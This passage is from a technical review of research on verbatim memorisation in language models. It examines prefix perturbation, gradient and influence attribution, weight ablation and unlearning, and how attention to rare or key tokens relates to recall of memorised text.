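These figures are not directly comparable with the 50-token test for memorised passages, because Speicher and colleagues scored one letter at a time and gave the model the correct letters just before it. If errors were independent, a model that gets each token right 99% of the time would complete 50 in a row only about 60% of the time, and a model that gets each right 90% of the time would almost never do so. The result for wider context still matters for natural text, because a 50-token prefix given by itself usually lacks the text that came before it in training. A passage might fail the test because the prompt no longer looks like the kind of document it came from.

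### Other text before the prefix, or instead of it

For each prefix of 32, 64 or 128 tokens, Satvaty and colleagues compared the results of using the prefix alone with the results of placing a document before it. They used the most closely related document from a collection of 67,655, and then the least related one. Adding the related document simulates a system that searches for relevant text and adds it to the prompt.

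The passages fell into a stable core, which were extractable under all three conditions, and a boundary group, which were extractable only in some contexts. The table shows the effect of adding the related document. The numbers of passages lost and gained were calculated from the set sizes and overlaps that Satvaty and colleagues report.

| Model | 32-token prefix | 64-token prefix | 128-token prefix |
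|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 116 extractable alone; 28 lost, 7 gained | 384 alone; 23 lost, 26 gained | 659 alone; 24 lost, 37 gained |
| OLMo 2 7B | 87 alone; 22 lost, 9 gained | 325 alone; 32 lost, 24 gained | 582 alone; 22 lost, 32 gained |
| Falcon 7B | 44 alone; 7 lost, 7 gained | 285 alone; 17 lost, 11 gained | 571 alone; 16 lost, 12 gained |

As the prefix grew from 32 to 128 tokens, many more passages became extractable, but the number lost when a document was added changed much less. For Llama, the document blocked extraction of about a quarter of the extractable passages at 32 tokens and under 4% at 128. Added documents tend to block extraction more often than they enable it, most clearly with short prefixes. At 128 tokens, the related documents enabled extraction of more passages than they blocked in two of the three models.

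Placing a document before an unchanged prefix sometimes had a very large effect. In one case, Llama had 32 tokens from the start of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", which addresses the urn as a "foster-child of silence". Given only this prefix, Llama assigned the next 32 tokens a log-probability of −21.2. Adding a document that included a discussion of words for someone who loves silence raised this to −8.8, which made the correct continuation about 250,000 times more probable. In another case, adding a question about website software before some standard text from the Yellow Pages lowered the log-probability in Falcon from −8.7 to −25.1. Satvaty and colleagues chose these examples because the changes were large, so they are not typical.

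A model can also reproduce training text without any prefix from its training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared several kinds of prompt on three models whose full training data is public. They sampled ten outputs per prompt and searched the training data for any match of at least 50 tokens, whether or not it came from the document that supplied the prompt.

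When the prompts were the first 50 tokens of training documents, 9.0 to 13.6% of outputs contained such a match. The rate was 0.4 to 0.9% for everyday sentences, 1.4 to 2.8% for sentences from unseen sources that resembled the training data, and 1.9 to 41.4% with no prompt. The 1.9% came from checking a model that wrote mostly Danish against an English collection, and the 41.4% came from OLMo 3 32B, whose long matches were mostly code and coding exercises.

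Reducing the prompt to nothing doesn't necessarily stop a model from reproducing training text, although it may reproduce a different text. A model can also reproduce a different text when prompted with a training prefix. In the same experiment, only 1.0 to 2.2% of outputs from training prefixes reproduced the next 50 tokens of the right document, so most of the long matches came from elsewhere in the training data. When a shortened prefix no longer produces the expected passage, the model may be reproducing another memorised one. A search of the whole training collection can detect this, but EM and BLEU can't when they compare the output only with the original passage.

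### Why deletion and replacement can name different tokens

Deleting a token removes its evidence for the memorised continuation, while replacing it also adds a new token that may make a different continuation more likely. The token that matters most can therefore differ between the two edits.

Suppose a model continues the invented prefix "The harbour office opens at nine and" with "closes", whose logit is 2.0 higher than that of its closest rival. "Harbour" contributes 1.5 of this lead and "nine" contributes 0.5. For simplicity, we assume that these contributions add up, which they need not do in a real transformer. Deleting "harbour" leaves a lead of 0.5 and deleting "nine" leaves 1.5, so the model still writes "closes" in both cases, and "harbour" looks more important. Suppose also that replacing "nine" with "midnight" raises the rival's logit by 2.5. This puts the rival ahead by 1.0,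 and recall stops. Replacing "harbour" with a neutral word still leaves a lead of 0.5. Replacement therefore identifies "nine" as the trigger, even though it contributed less to the original lead.

The random-string experiments give direct evidence of this effect. Speicher and colleagues replaced the letters at the same earlier positions with either varied letters or one repeated letter, and only the repeated letter lowered accuracy substantially. Since both replacements removed the original letters, the difference must come from the new letters.

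The shift in position caused by deletion can also mislead. In the invented example, if the shift reduces the lead of "closes" by another 0.8, deleting "harbour" turns a lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.3 and recall stops. An experimenter might then attribute the whole effect to the missing word, when part of it came from the shift. How much this matters depends on the model. Speicher and colleagues found that changing the content of the earlier text hardly affected GPT-2 and OPT, which use absolute position embeddings, but changing its length affected them strongly. The Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 models, which encode relative positions, showed the opposite pattern as long as some earlier text remained.

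GPT-Neo also uses absolute positions, so deletions may affect it in the same way. But the effect is probably smaller for a widely copied sign-up form, because copies of the form can start almost anywhere in the context window, while each random string was always at the same positions during training.

Cutting from the end can identify yet another token, because the model then has to predict the removed text itself, so the method can only find tokens that the model fails to predict. In the Fazalur Rehman biography, "hockey" can't be the divergence point, because the model predicts it correctly after "field". But replacing "hockey" with a random word could easily stop the model from reproducing the rest of the biography.

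## Gradients at the edited token and the first changed token

Every edit described so far needs its own run of the model, and the output doesn't show where in the network the effect arises. Gradients help with both problems, because a single forward and backward pass computes them for every weight and token position.

### From millions of gradients to one score per matrix

Stoehr and colleagues ran GPT-Neo 125M on whole passages and computed the NLL of the last 50 tokens. They then took the gradient of this loss with respect to each weight. Write $\theta_{l,c,d}$ for weight number $d$ in component $c$ of layer $l$, where a component is a single weight matrix. Each layer has 50 of them: four for each of the 12 attention heads and two in the MLP. The score of a component is the largest absolute gradient among its weights:

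$$S_{l,c} = \max_d \left|\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{NLL}}{\partial \theta_{l,c,d}}\right|$$

This turns about 85 million gradients into 600 scores, few enough to plot as a heat map, but it uses the gradient of only one weight per matrix. If one matrix has a single weight with a gradient of 0.5 and the rest near 0, while every weight in another has a gradient of 0.4, the first matrix gets the higher score, even though a small change to the whole of the second could change the loss far more.

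The maximum also tends to be larger for large matrices, because they have more weights that could produce an extreme value. An MLP matrix in this model has 48 times as many weights as a matrix in an attention head. Comparing heads with heads, or the same component across layers, is therefore safer than comparing heads with MLPs.

### Why memorised text gives small gradients

Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$, $p_v$ its probability and $c$ the correct next token. The loss at one position is

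$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

and its gradients with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v \quad (v \neq c)$$

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the gradient at its logit is −0.01. If the probability is 0.2, the gradient is −0.8, which is 80 times as large. The gradients at all the other logits add up to $1 - p_c$, so they shrink by the same factor. The chain rule carries this factor back to every weight $\theta$ in the network:

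$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = (1 - p_c)\left(\sum_{v \neq c} \frac{p_v}{1 - p_c}\,\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The bracket measures how the weight affects the gap between the correct token and competing tokens. The factor in front shrinks towards 0 as the model's probability for the correct token approaches 1, which is called saturation. A weight can therefore be essential to recalling a token and still have a gradient close to 0.

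Because the NLL averages over 50 positions, the least certain tokens contribute most to its gradient. If a model gives 49 tokens a probability of 0.99 and one token 0.5, the gradient at the uncertain token's logit has magnitude 0.5, about the same as the other 49 combined. The gradient of a memorised passage may therefore mostly reflect the few tokens that the model nearly gets wrong. Also, not every memorised passage is saturated. The newsletter form with an NLL of 1.07 must contain many tokens with modest probabilities.

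### The layer finding

Stoehr and colleagues averaged the scores over 50 memorised and 50 non-memorised passages. The non-memorised passages had larger gradients overall, as the formula predicts. The layers with the largest gradients also differed, but the paper's accounts of how they differed conflict. According to the abstract, memorised passages have larger gradients in lower layers than non-memorised ones. According to the conclusion, memorised passages have more gradient in lower layers and non-memorised passages have more in higher layers. But the caption of the main heat map associates memorised passages with "lower absolute gradients in lower layers of the model".

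According to the clearest version of the finding, a caption in the appendix, memorised passages have less gradient overall, and their lower layers tend to have the higher gradients. This is best read as a smaller total gradient for memorised passages, with a larger share of it in the lower layers, which can be reconciled with the other statements. For example, suppose a memorised passage has a total gradient of 10, with 6 in the lower half of the model, and a non-memorised passage has a total of 100, with 40 in the lower half. The memorised passage then has less gradient in the lower half (6 against 40) but a larger share of its total there (60% against 40%).

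The appendix also covers passages the model partly reproduced, with EM scores of 11 to 29 and 30 to 49. The pattern shifted smoothly from the non-memorised group to the memorised one, with no sudden change at full recall.

Saturation can't fully explain the difference in shares, because at any single position the factor $1 - p_c$ scales all layers equally. But the two groups contain different kinds of text. Memorised passages are often code and standard forms, and lower layers might matter more for such text, whether or not the model has memorised it. A comparison with unseen code and forms would help to separate the effect of memorisation from that of text type.

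### Activation gradients at the two positions

To find out which token positions matter, Stoehr and colleagues scored activations in the same way, with an extra index $i$ for the position:

$$S_{l,c,i} = \max_d \left|\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{NLL}}{\partial h_{l,c,i,d}}\right|$$

Here $h_{l,c,i,d}$ is entry $d$ of the vector that component $c$ in layer $l$ computes at position $i$, such as a head's key, query or value.

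They computed these scores for 50 memorised passages and their edited versions, using the edit that changed each continuation most. In each pair, they looked at the positions of the edited token and the first changed token. The key and query activations in layer 2 (the third layer, since numbering starts at 0) had notably large gradients. At the first changed token, the query gradients were generally larger.

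This fits how attention works, because a small change to the edited token's key or to a later position's query can alter how much information passes between them. However, the comparison included only memorised passages. Layer 2 keys and queries might have large gradients for any text, in which case the result would be weak evidence about recall.

A transformer predicts each token from the vector at the position before it. If the first changed token is at position 58, the model predicted it from the vector at position 57, and the activations at position 58 can affect only later tokens. Stoehr and colleagues don't mention shifting the index by one. If they didn't, the gradients at the first changed token show how the model continues after that token rather than why it produced that token.

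### Screening token edits

Search methods that shortlist token edits by gradient rely on a simple estimate. The model represents the token at position $i$ by an embedding vector $e_{x_i}$. Replacing it with token $v$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_{x_i}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{x_i}}$$

Multiplying the gradients at all 50 prefix positions by the embedding table estimates the effect of each of the 2.5 million possible single-token replacements. The most promising replacements form the shortlist. Attribution patching applies the same approximation to swapped activations.

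The estimate is reliable only for small steps. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent formula to predict the effect of changing a group of weights, and the error in that prediction grows with the square of the step size. An experimenter can make a weight update as small as necessary, but the step taken by replacing a token is fixed by the distance between the two embeddings.

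Saturation makes the problem worse for memorised text. The table shows two hypothetical edits, each affecting one output token with a single serious rival. The lead is the correct token's logit minus the rival's.

| Edit | Lead before | Lead after | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | Continues |
| B | 5.0 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 3.04 | Stops |

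The estimate ranks edit A above edit B, although A doesn't harm recall and B stops it. Before edit B, the model gives the correct token a probability close to 1, so a small change barely affects the loss, and the estimate assumes the loss will respond just as weakly to a larger one.

Taking the gradient of the lead instead of the loss removes this particular error. If the lead responds linearly to the edit, the estimated fall is 0.3 for A and 8 for B, which puts them in the right order. But the response may not be linear, because the attention weights also come from a softmax and can saturate.

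Another remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the old value and the new one. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, do this for weight updates, using 100 points per update. For edit B, five evenly spaced points are enough to give 3.04, which is correct to two decimal places. Averaging doesn't help with screening, though, because each candidate would need its own five forward and backward passes, while testing the edit directly takes one forward pass. It is more useful for dividing a known effect among positions or weights.

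### Fine-tuning 0.1% of the weights

To test whether the high-gradient weights really matter for recall, Stoehr and colleagues tried to remove memorised passages by changing only those weights. They used a contrastive objective, which fine-tuning minimises:

$$\mathrm{CO} = -\,\mathrm{NLL}(x^{\mathrm{M}};\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x^{\mathrm{NM}};\theta,\theta_0)$$

The first term rewards a higher loss on a memorised passage $x^{\mathrm{M}}$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises the model for moving away from the predictions it made with its original weights $\theta_0$ on a batch of non-memorised passages $x^{\mathrm{NM}}$. When Stoehr and colleagues used this objective to score components, the value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1 had the highest score.

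They trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest absolute gradients, taking ten steps with the Adam optimiser. This was about 85,000 weights, since they excluded the embeddings and bias terms. They aimed to lower the EM of memorised passages from 50 to 0 without changing the model's continuations of non-memorised passages.

Changing only these weights lowered EM on the memorised passages more than changing all the weights did, and it did less damage to the other continuations. Changing a random 0.1% of the weights didn't work. Stoehr and colleagues also tried to make the model write the altered continuation from an edited prefix instead of the memorised one, by replacing the first term with the NLL of the altered text. Changing the selected 0.1% worked about as well as changing all the weights, but replacing the passage was harder than removing it.

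Some of this outcome follows from how the weights were chosen. In its first step, Adam moves every selected weight by about the same distance $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. The objective therefore falls by roughly

$$\eta \sum_{d\, \in\, \text{selected}} |g_d|$$

where $g_d$ is the gradient of the objective with respect to weight $d$. Choosing the largest gradients makes this sum as large as possible, so a random set of the same size always starts more slowly, wherever the model stores the text. If the selected gradients are 50 times the average, the random set would need about 50 times as many steps to make the same progress at its initial rate. The experiment stopped at ten. The random set might have worked eventually, perhaps with more damage to other text.

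The KL term also does not affect the gradients at the start. The model is still at $\theta_0$, so the divergence is at its minimum of 0 and its gradient is 0. If Stoehr and colleagues chose the weights at that point, the choice depended only on the memorised passages, and the contrast with other text affected the gradients only from the second step.

The improvement over full fine-tuning is more informative. It shows that changing a small set of weights, chosen by gradient, is enough to stop recall with limited side effects, but not that those weights store the text.

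### Successful edits and stored text

Fine-tuning could stop a model from producing a passage by erasing the stored text, blocking access to it or making another continuation more likely, and EM would fall in each case. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit at a chosen location doesn't show that the location was necessary, that it was the best choice, or that stronger evidence for a location leads to better edits there.

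Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit can be misleading. They studied truthfulness, not memorised text, in a model with 7 billion parameters. A standard method selected 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and a simple edit to those heads worked much better than the same edit to random heads. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of heads, the difference largely disappeared, and the random heads were often as good as the selected ones. Of 24 heads they tested individually, five gave results as good as fine-tuning the whole model. The original advantage came largely from a weak editing method that happened to suit the selected heads, and the ten-step test may have a similar bias.

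The most direct test for memorised facts is to decide in advance where a model will store them. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on questions about fictitious authors. While the models learned the facts that would later be removed, only a random 10% of the vectors in the MLP output matrices could change. The researchers then tried to remove those facts by updating either the same 10% or a different 10%. Across four removal methods, the two choices gave nearly the same balance between forgetting and retention, and no difference was close to statistically significant. Random vectors also gave a better balance than those chosen by three published localisation methods.

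This seems to conflict with the failure of random weights in GPT-Neo, but the random sets in the later study covered 10% of the candidate vectors, compared with 0.1% of the weights in GPT-Neo. Lee and colleagues also compared the methods throughout removal. With enough weights and enough steps, the location of the weights may matter much less.

Qian and colleagues also found that the place where a model stores a fact is often not the best place to intervene. They inserted synthetic facts into known parts of a 7-billion-parameter model and built a score that identified the storage location with an AUROC of 0.981 (the chance that the score ranks a true location above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing). Yet the storage location was the better place to remove the fact for only 17 of 36 targets. Training small added matrices (LoRA) worked better than the alternative for 35 of the 36. How easily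 the weights could be adjusted apparently mattered more than where the fact was stored.

Storage location may still matter. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained models to store invented personal details in known sets of individual weights. SimNPO, a leading removal method, suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method that was given the right weights. But SimNPO's changes were spread almost at random, with a localisation score of 0.515 on the same scale, against 0.915 for the informed method. The informed method's removals of email addresses also held up better under later fine-tuning. The two methods used different objectives, so location may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the result confirms that a model can stop producing a text after changes that mostly miss the weights where it is stored.

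Even good localisation may not isolate a single passage. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) compared five ways of finding the MLP neurons behind a memorised sequence. With the best of them, switching off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. But with all five, it was hard to erase one sequence without harming others, so the neurons they found were probably shared between sequences. The 0.1% of weights in GPT-Neo may also be shared, particularly since Stoehr and colleagues combined gradients from 50 passages to remove several at once.

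### Influence over the course of training

A gradient in the finished model shows what would change the loss now, not how the model came to memorise the text. Eichin and colleagues studied memorisation during training in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They estimated how much each training sequence, acting through each weight, lowered or raised the loss on a memorised sequence $x$. At training step $s$, the influence of a training sequence $z$ is

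$$\mathcal{I}_s^z(x) = -\,\Phi_s(x) \cdot u_s^z$$

where $\Phi_s(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the path of the weight update, and $u_s^z$ is the part of the update due to $z$, which the optimiser subtracts from the weights. A negative influence means that $z$ lowered the loss on $x$. Since the dot product is a sum over weights, it also gives each weight its own influence.

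The sample had 32 sequences in each of four groups: memorised sequences with more than five copies in the training data ("recited"), memorised sequences with five or fewer ("recollected"), and two control groups with similar numbers of copies. Each sequence was 64 tokens long and counted as memorised if the model reproduced the last 32 tokens when given the first 32. Pythia's developers did not release the optimiser's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each of 33 saved checkpoints, with the sampled sequences added to the batch.

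Memorised sequences reinforced themselves more strongly than controls. The cosine between a sequence's averaged gradient and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences through most of training, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for controls. The effect was strongest in the lower layers, where the loss on memorised sequences was also most sensitive to changes in the weights. This supports the layer finding from GPT-Neo with a different method and model family. Code can't explain the result here, because Eichin and colleagues filtered it out.

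Recited sequences also produced the smallest updates of the four groups, but their loss was the most sensitive along the update path. Saturation may explain both. The gradient is small while the model predicts a sequence confidently, and grows as the update moves the weights away from that point.

For the ablation, Eichin and colleagues summed each weight's influence over the 64 memorised sequences and all checkpoints up to a chosen step. They then set the weights with the most negative totals to zero in the final model and counted how many of the sequences it could still reproduce. As a baseline, they zeroed random sets of weights of the same size.

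In Pythia 1B, influences from the first 2,000 steps, less than 2% of training, were enough to find the relevant weights. Zeroing the top 0.02% of weights brought the number of reproducible sequences close to 0. With influences from later in training, it was enough to zero 0.002%, about 16,000 of the roughly 800 million weights outside the embeddings. The smaller ablations raised the loss on control sequences by less than 0.1, and only the largest broke the model's general behaviour. Similar ablations worked in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. When the selection included the embeddings, ablation damaged memorisation and general ability together, even though the embeddings had some of the largest influences.

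Most of the zeroed weights were in attention layers, although self-reinforcement was strongest in the MLPs. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, removing a single attention head was nearly enough to stop the model reproducing memorised text. Zeroing head 0 in layer 0 left only 5 recited sequences and 1 recollected one, but it raised the control loss by about 0.25. The same search found no such head in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more.

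This is stronger evidence than the ten-step test in one respect, because fine-tuning can teach a model to avoid a passage, whereas zeroing weights only removes them, so recall must have depended on those weights. But Eichin and colleagues chose a single set of weights using all 64 sequences, then tested the ablation on the same sequences. The zeroed weights may belong to a mechanism the model uses to retrieve many memorised texts, while the texts themselves are stored elsewhere.

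## Attention to rare tokens

The value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1 of GPT-Neo 125M stood out in the gradient scores. A large gradient shows that the loss is sensitive to this matrix, but it doesn't show what the head does with a passage. Stoehr and colleagues therefore examined which prefix tokens the head takes information from.

### Reading attention back to the prefix

A head's attention weights are a softmax of the products of its query and key vectors. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

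$$a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

Many models also divide the products $q_i \cdot k_j$ by a constant before this step. The weights from one position are all positive and add up to 1. Stoehr and colleagues examined the weights from the first generated token to the 50 prefix tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly, each token would get about 0.02.

A token's effect on the head's output depends on more than its attention weight. The head multiplies the weight for position $j$ by the vector $x_j W_V W_O$, whose length varies. A weight of 0.4 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.2, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 4 contributes 0.4. Layer 1 is the model's second layer, so the vector at "email" already includes information that layer 0 brought in from earlier words. A head that attends to "email" may therefore be using information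 from part of the surrounding phrase.

The starting position raises the same indexing question as the gradients at the first changed token. The first generated token is at position 51, so attention from that position can only help predict later tokens. If Stoehr and colleagues measured from there, the weights show attention after the model has begun recalling the text.

### What head 2 in layer 1 attends to

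In the newsletter sign-up form, head 2 attended to tokens such as "Subscribe", "Washington" and "offers", and to "email", the token whose replacement had lowered EM by 45. Heads 3 to 11 in the same layer favoured punctuation and common function words. The gradients of the value activations showed a similar pattern. For head 2 they were large at "Subscribe" and "Washington", while for most other heads they were larger at neighbouring tokens such as "." and "of".

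To check this beyond one form, Stoehr and colleagues counted how often each of the 34,562 different tokens in their sample of the Pile occurs. They ranked the tokens of each prefix from 0 (the rarest) to 49 (the most common), allowing ties, and added up the attention that each head gave to each rank. For head 2, attention and frequency had a correlation of −0.97, the strongest link to rare tokens of any head they compared.

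The correlation of −0.97 appears to describe totals over many passages, and averaging can make a weak tendency look very regular. For example, a head's average weight might fall steadily from 0.03 for the rarest token to 0.01 for the most common, while individual weights vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.03. The correlation would then be only about −0.19 across individual tokens but almost exactly −1 across averages from 13,450 passages. Head 2 therefore may not pick out the rarest token in every passage.

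Because tied tokens share a rank, the highest ranks often receive no attention, as Stoehr and colleagues note. This lowers the attention totals at the ranks for the most common tokens in every head, so comparing heads is more informative than the value of −0.97 itself.

The most important limitation is that the correlation covers all 13,450 passages in the sample, and GPT-Neo had memorised only 442 of them. It therefore describes the head's behaviour on text in general, and doesn't show that the head attends more to rare tokens when the model is reproducing a memorised passage.

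### The rare-word lookup hypothesis

Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may compute a signature of each passage as a "bag of its rare words" and use that signature to look the passage up in memory. On this account, head 2 would combine information from the distinctive tokens into a weighted sum that identifies the passage, and later components would respond to that sum by producing the memorised continuation.

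The correlation supports only the collecting step. Attention to rare tokens is useful for many other purposes, since "Washington" is a better clue to the topic of a text than "of" is. A head could attend to rare tokens in every passage even if no lookup takes place.

Order also seems to matter more than the word "bag" implies. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 16 shuffles disturbed the largest Pythia model at least as much as 16 replacements. If the model does use a signature, the signature probably includes some information about order.

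### Distinctive tokens as identifiers

There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that distinctive tokens make passages easier to memorise. The master's thesis *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models* (Álvarez Lucendo, 2026) reviews several earlier results. Tirumala and colleagues found that models memorise nouns and numbers much faster than other parts of speech, and suggested that these words act as identifiers for their training examples. Morris and colleagues found that memorisation rises with TF-IDF, a score that is high for words common in one text but rare in the collection. The text with the highest TF-IDF, a sequence of Japanese words, was the third most memorised of 260,000, and the model could reproduce it from a single token.

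Álvarez Lucendo tested the idea on small GPT-2-style models, trained until they had memorised a fixed dataset. One dataset mixed 250 passages from Wikipedia with 250 sequences of random tokens. When the random tokens came from a vocabulary of 10, the model memorised the Wikipedia passages first. With vocabularies of 1,000 and 10,000, it memorised the random sequences first. The random sequences had no grammar or meaning to help the model, but each token was much more distinctive.

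A larger vocabulary also puts more information into each sequence, so a second experiment held the amount of information constant. Every prefix contained 240 bits, as 120 tokens from a vocabulary of 4, 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024, or one of three combinations of length and vocabulary size in between. The model memorised the continuations fastest with the largest vocabulary.

Each dataset had 2,000 sequences. With 1,024 possible tokens, about two other sequences share any given token at a given position, so one token usually narrows the choice to a few sequences and two nearly always identify the sequence. With only 4 possible tokens, it takes ten tokens to narrow the choice as far as two do with 1,024. However, the prefixes also differed in length, and part of the advantage may come from the model having fewer positions to search in a prefix of 24 tokens than in one of 120.

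### K-arity

Álvarez Lucendo uses the term K-arity for the number of prefix tokens that the model needs jointly to determine the continuation. A dataset has K-arity $K$ if, for every position $t$ in the continuation, there are $K$ prefix positions $\varphi_1(t), \dots, \varphi_K(t)$ such that

$$H\left(x_t \mid x_{\varphi_1(t)}, \dots, x_{\varphi_K(t)},\, t\right) = 0$$

and no smaller selection of those positions is enough. $H$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $x_t$ that remains once the listed values are known.

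In the invented example below, each prefix has two tokens and each continuation has one.

| Prefix | Continuation when K = 1 | Continuation when K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| red key | left | left |
| red coin | left | right |
| blue key | right | right |
| blue coin | right | left |

When K is 1, the colour alone determines the continuation. "Red" always leads to "left", while "key" leaves two equally likely continuations, or 1 bit of uncertainty. When K is 2, either token alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and only the pair determines the continuation.

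If a model has learned the K = 1 column, changing the colour in the prefix alters its output, but changing "red key" to "red coin" does not. If it has learned the K = 2 column, changing either token alters the output. A token can therefore be a trigger without being enough to identify the passage.

In the synthetic experiments, the model memorised datasets with K = 1 fastest, then K = 2, then K = 3. Álvarez Lucendo also examined attention in one-layer models, using datasets that kept the relevant prefix tokens at the same positions. With K = 1, attention to the relevant position peaked at about 0.60. With K = 2, the model attended to both relevant positions, but the peak was only about 0.16. With K = 3, the pattern was much noisier.

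The thesis attributes this decline to attention weights adding up to 1, so a head must divide them among the relevant tokens. This is probably only part of the explanation, because splitting 0.60 evenly between two tokens would give each 0.30, not 0.16. The one-layer model described in the thesis also has eight heads, so different heads could concentrate on different tokens. Combining the tokens may be harder to learn than finding them, because in the K = 2 column neither "red" nor "key" favours either answer by itself.

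### No effect in natural text

The effect disappeared when Álvarez Lucendo tested ordinary language. In one set of Wikipedia passages, each passage had a token at a fixed position in the prefix that no other passage had there. In a comparison set, no single position identified the passage. The model memorised both sets at nearly the same rate.

Translating the prefixes, adding a unique identifier to the translated prefixes, and using datasets in Latin or a mixture of languages also made no clear difference. Another test used 100 passages about US politics, each with nine paraphrases, which should have made them harder to tell apart. The model memorised this set about as fast as 1,000 unrelated passages. When a prefix contained an added identifier, attention remained spread over many other tokens.

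Álvarez Lucendo argues that these results don't refute the identifier account, because ordinary text already contains enough clues to identify a passage, and one more makes little difference. That is plausible, but it makes the account less useful as a guide to real passages. If many different tokens can identify a passage, an experimenter can't tell whether recall depends on one of them just from knowing that it is unique.

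These experiments also measured how quickly a model memorises text, whereas prefix perturbation tests which parts of the prefix a trained model uses. A rare token could speed up learning early in training but become unnecessary once the model has also learned to use the rest of the prefix.

### Shuffled sequences

Text full of unusual token combinations should be easy to memorise if identifying the passage were the only difficulty. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* tests this on Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers took checkpoints from 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps and continued training them on the Pile, inserting new sequences at regular intervals.

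The new sequences came from 100 web texts of 256 tokens, published after the Pile was collected. The researchers also made a version of each text with its tokens shuffled. For each sequence, they tried prompts of 8 to 64 tokens and recorded the longest exact match.

On average, the models memorised longer stretches of the original texts than of the shuffled ones. The exception was the 2.8-billion-parameter checkpoint from step 10,000. In a separate test, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on each sequence once reproduced at most about 12 tokens of the originals and 5 of the shuffled versions.

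This is good evidence against a pure identifier account. Each shuffled text has the same rare tokens as its original, so those tokens, regardless of order, would identify it equally well. But the model must also produce the continuation, and in shuffled text it has to memorise nearly every token separately because it can't fill in many of them from grammar and context, as it can in ordinary text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, in fact fell faster during training for the memorised shuffled sequences, although it started higher.

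Rare tokens may still help the model find the passage. The same researchers tested which prefix tokens each recalled token depends on. In sequences without clear structure, recalled tokens depended on more of the relatively rare prefix tokens. In ordinary text, many dependencies followed syntax instead, such as an object depending on its verb.

This also helps to explain why Álvarez Lucendo's models memorised some random sequences faster than Wikipedia. The models started with token and position embeddings from a trained GPT-2 but were otherwise untrained, and they were then trained on only 500 sequences. They had little knowledge of language to help them fill in ordinary text, so distinctive tokens probably mattered more.

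### Guessed and recalled text

The exact-match test doesn't distinguish recalling a passage from guessing it, but the injection experiments can, because each model trained on the new sequences had a control version that wasn't. The 160-million-parameter control could correctly predict about 25% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, so a correct output at those positions doesn't require memory of the passage.

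Whole passages can be guessed as well. Among sequences that Pythia 6.9B reproduced, the researchers examined the 6% that were rarest in the training data. They sorted them into four types:

- templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt (54%)
- variants of other texts, differing in spacing, punctuation or wording (21%)
- continuations of a pattern, such as a numbered list (17%)
- combinations of frequent patterns (8%)

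Some of these had near-copies in the training data that the count did not include. Others could be completed by a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on them.

A model doesn't need to retrieve a passage that it can guess, and parts of the sign-up forms and code in GPT-Neo's memorised set may be guessable. If head 2 retrieves stored passages, disabling it should affect recalled passages more than guessed ones. The correlation with token frequency can't show this difference, because it pools both kinds with thousands of passages that the model never reproduced.

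### Blocking attention to keywords

Attention weights alone can't show that a model depends on the information it collects through attention. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, using seven models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. They selected excerpts from well-known books that each model could continue correctly for 40 tokens after a 512-token prompt. They then interfered with attention to certain words by setting those words' key vectors to zero, in one to four selected heads for most models.

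As a control, the researchers did the same to an equal number of random words. Disrupting keywords reduced recall more than disrupting random words in every model except the two Llama 2 models. The difference was largest in OLMo 2 13B, where they changed every attention head instead of a few. In that model, disrupting keywords sharply reduced recall, while disrupting random words had little effect.

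Setting a keyword's key to zero leaves some attention on it, although Dinh and colleagues describe this as blocking attention completely. The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ becomes 0, and $e^0$ is 1. Suppose a keyword has a product of 2 and two other words have −1 each. Setting the keyword's key to zero lowers its weight from 0.91 to 0.58. If its product had been negative, its weight would have risen. The experiment therefore disturbs attention to keywords without removing it, and may understate how much recall depends on them.

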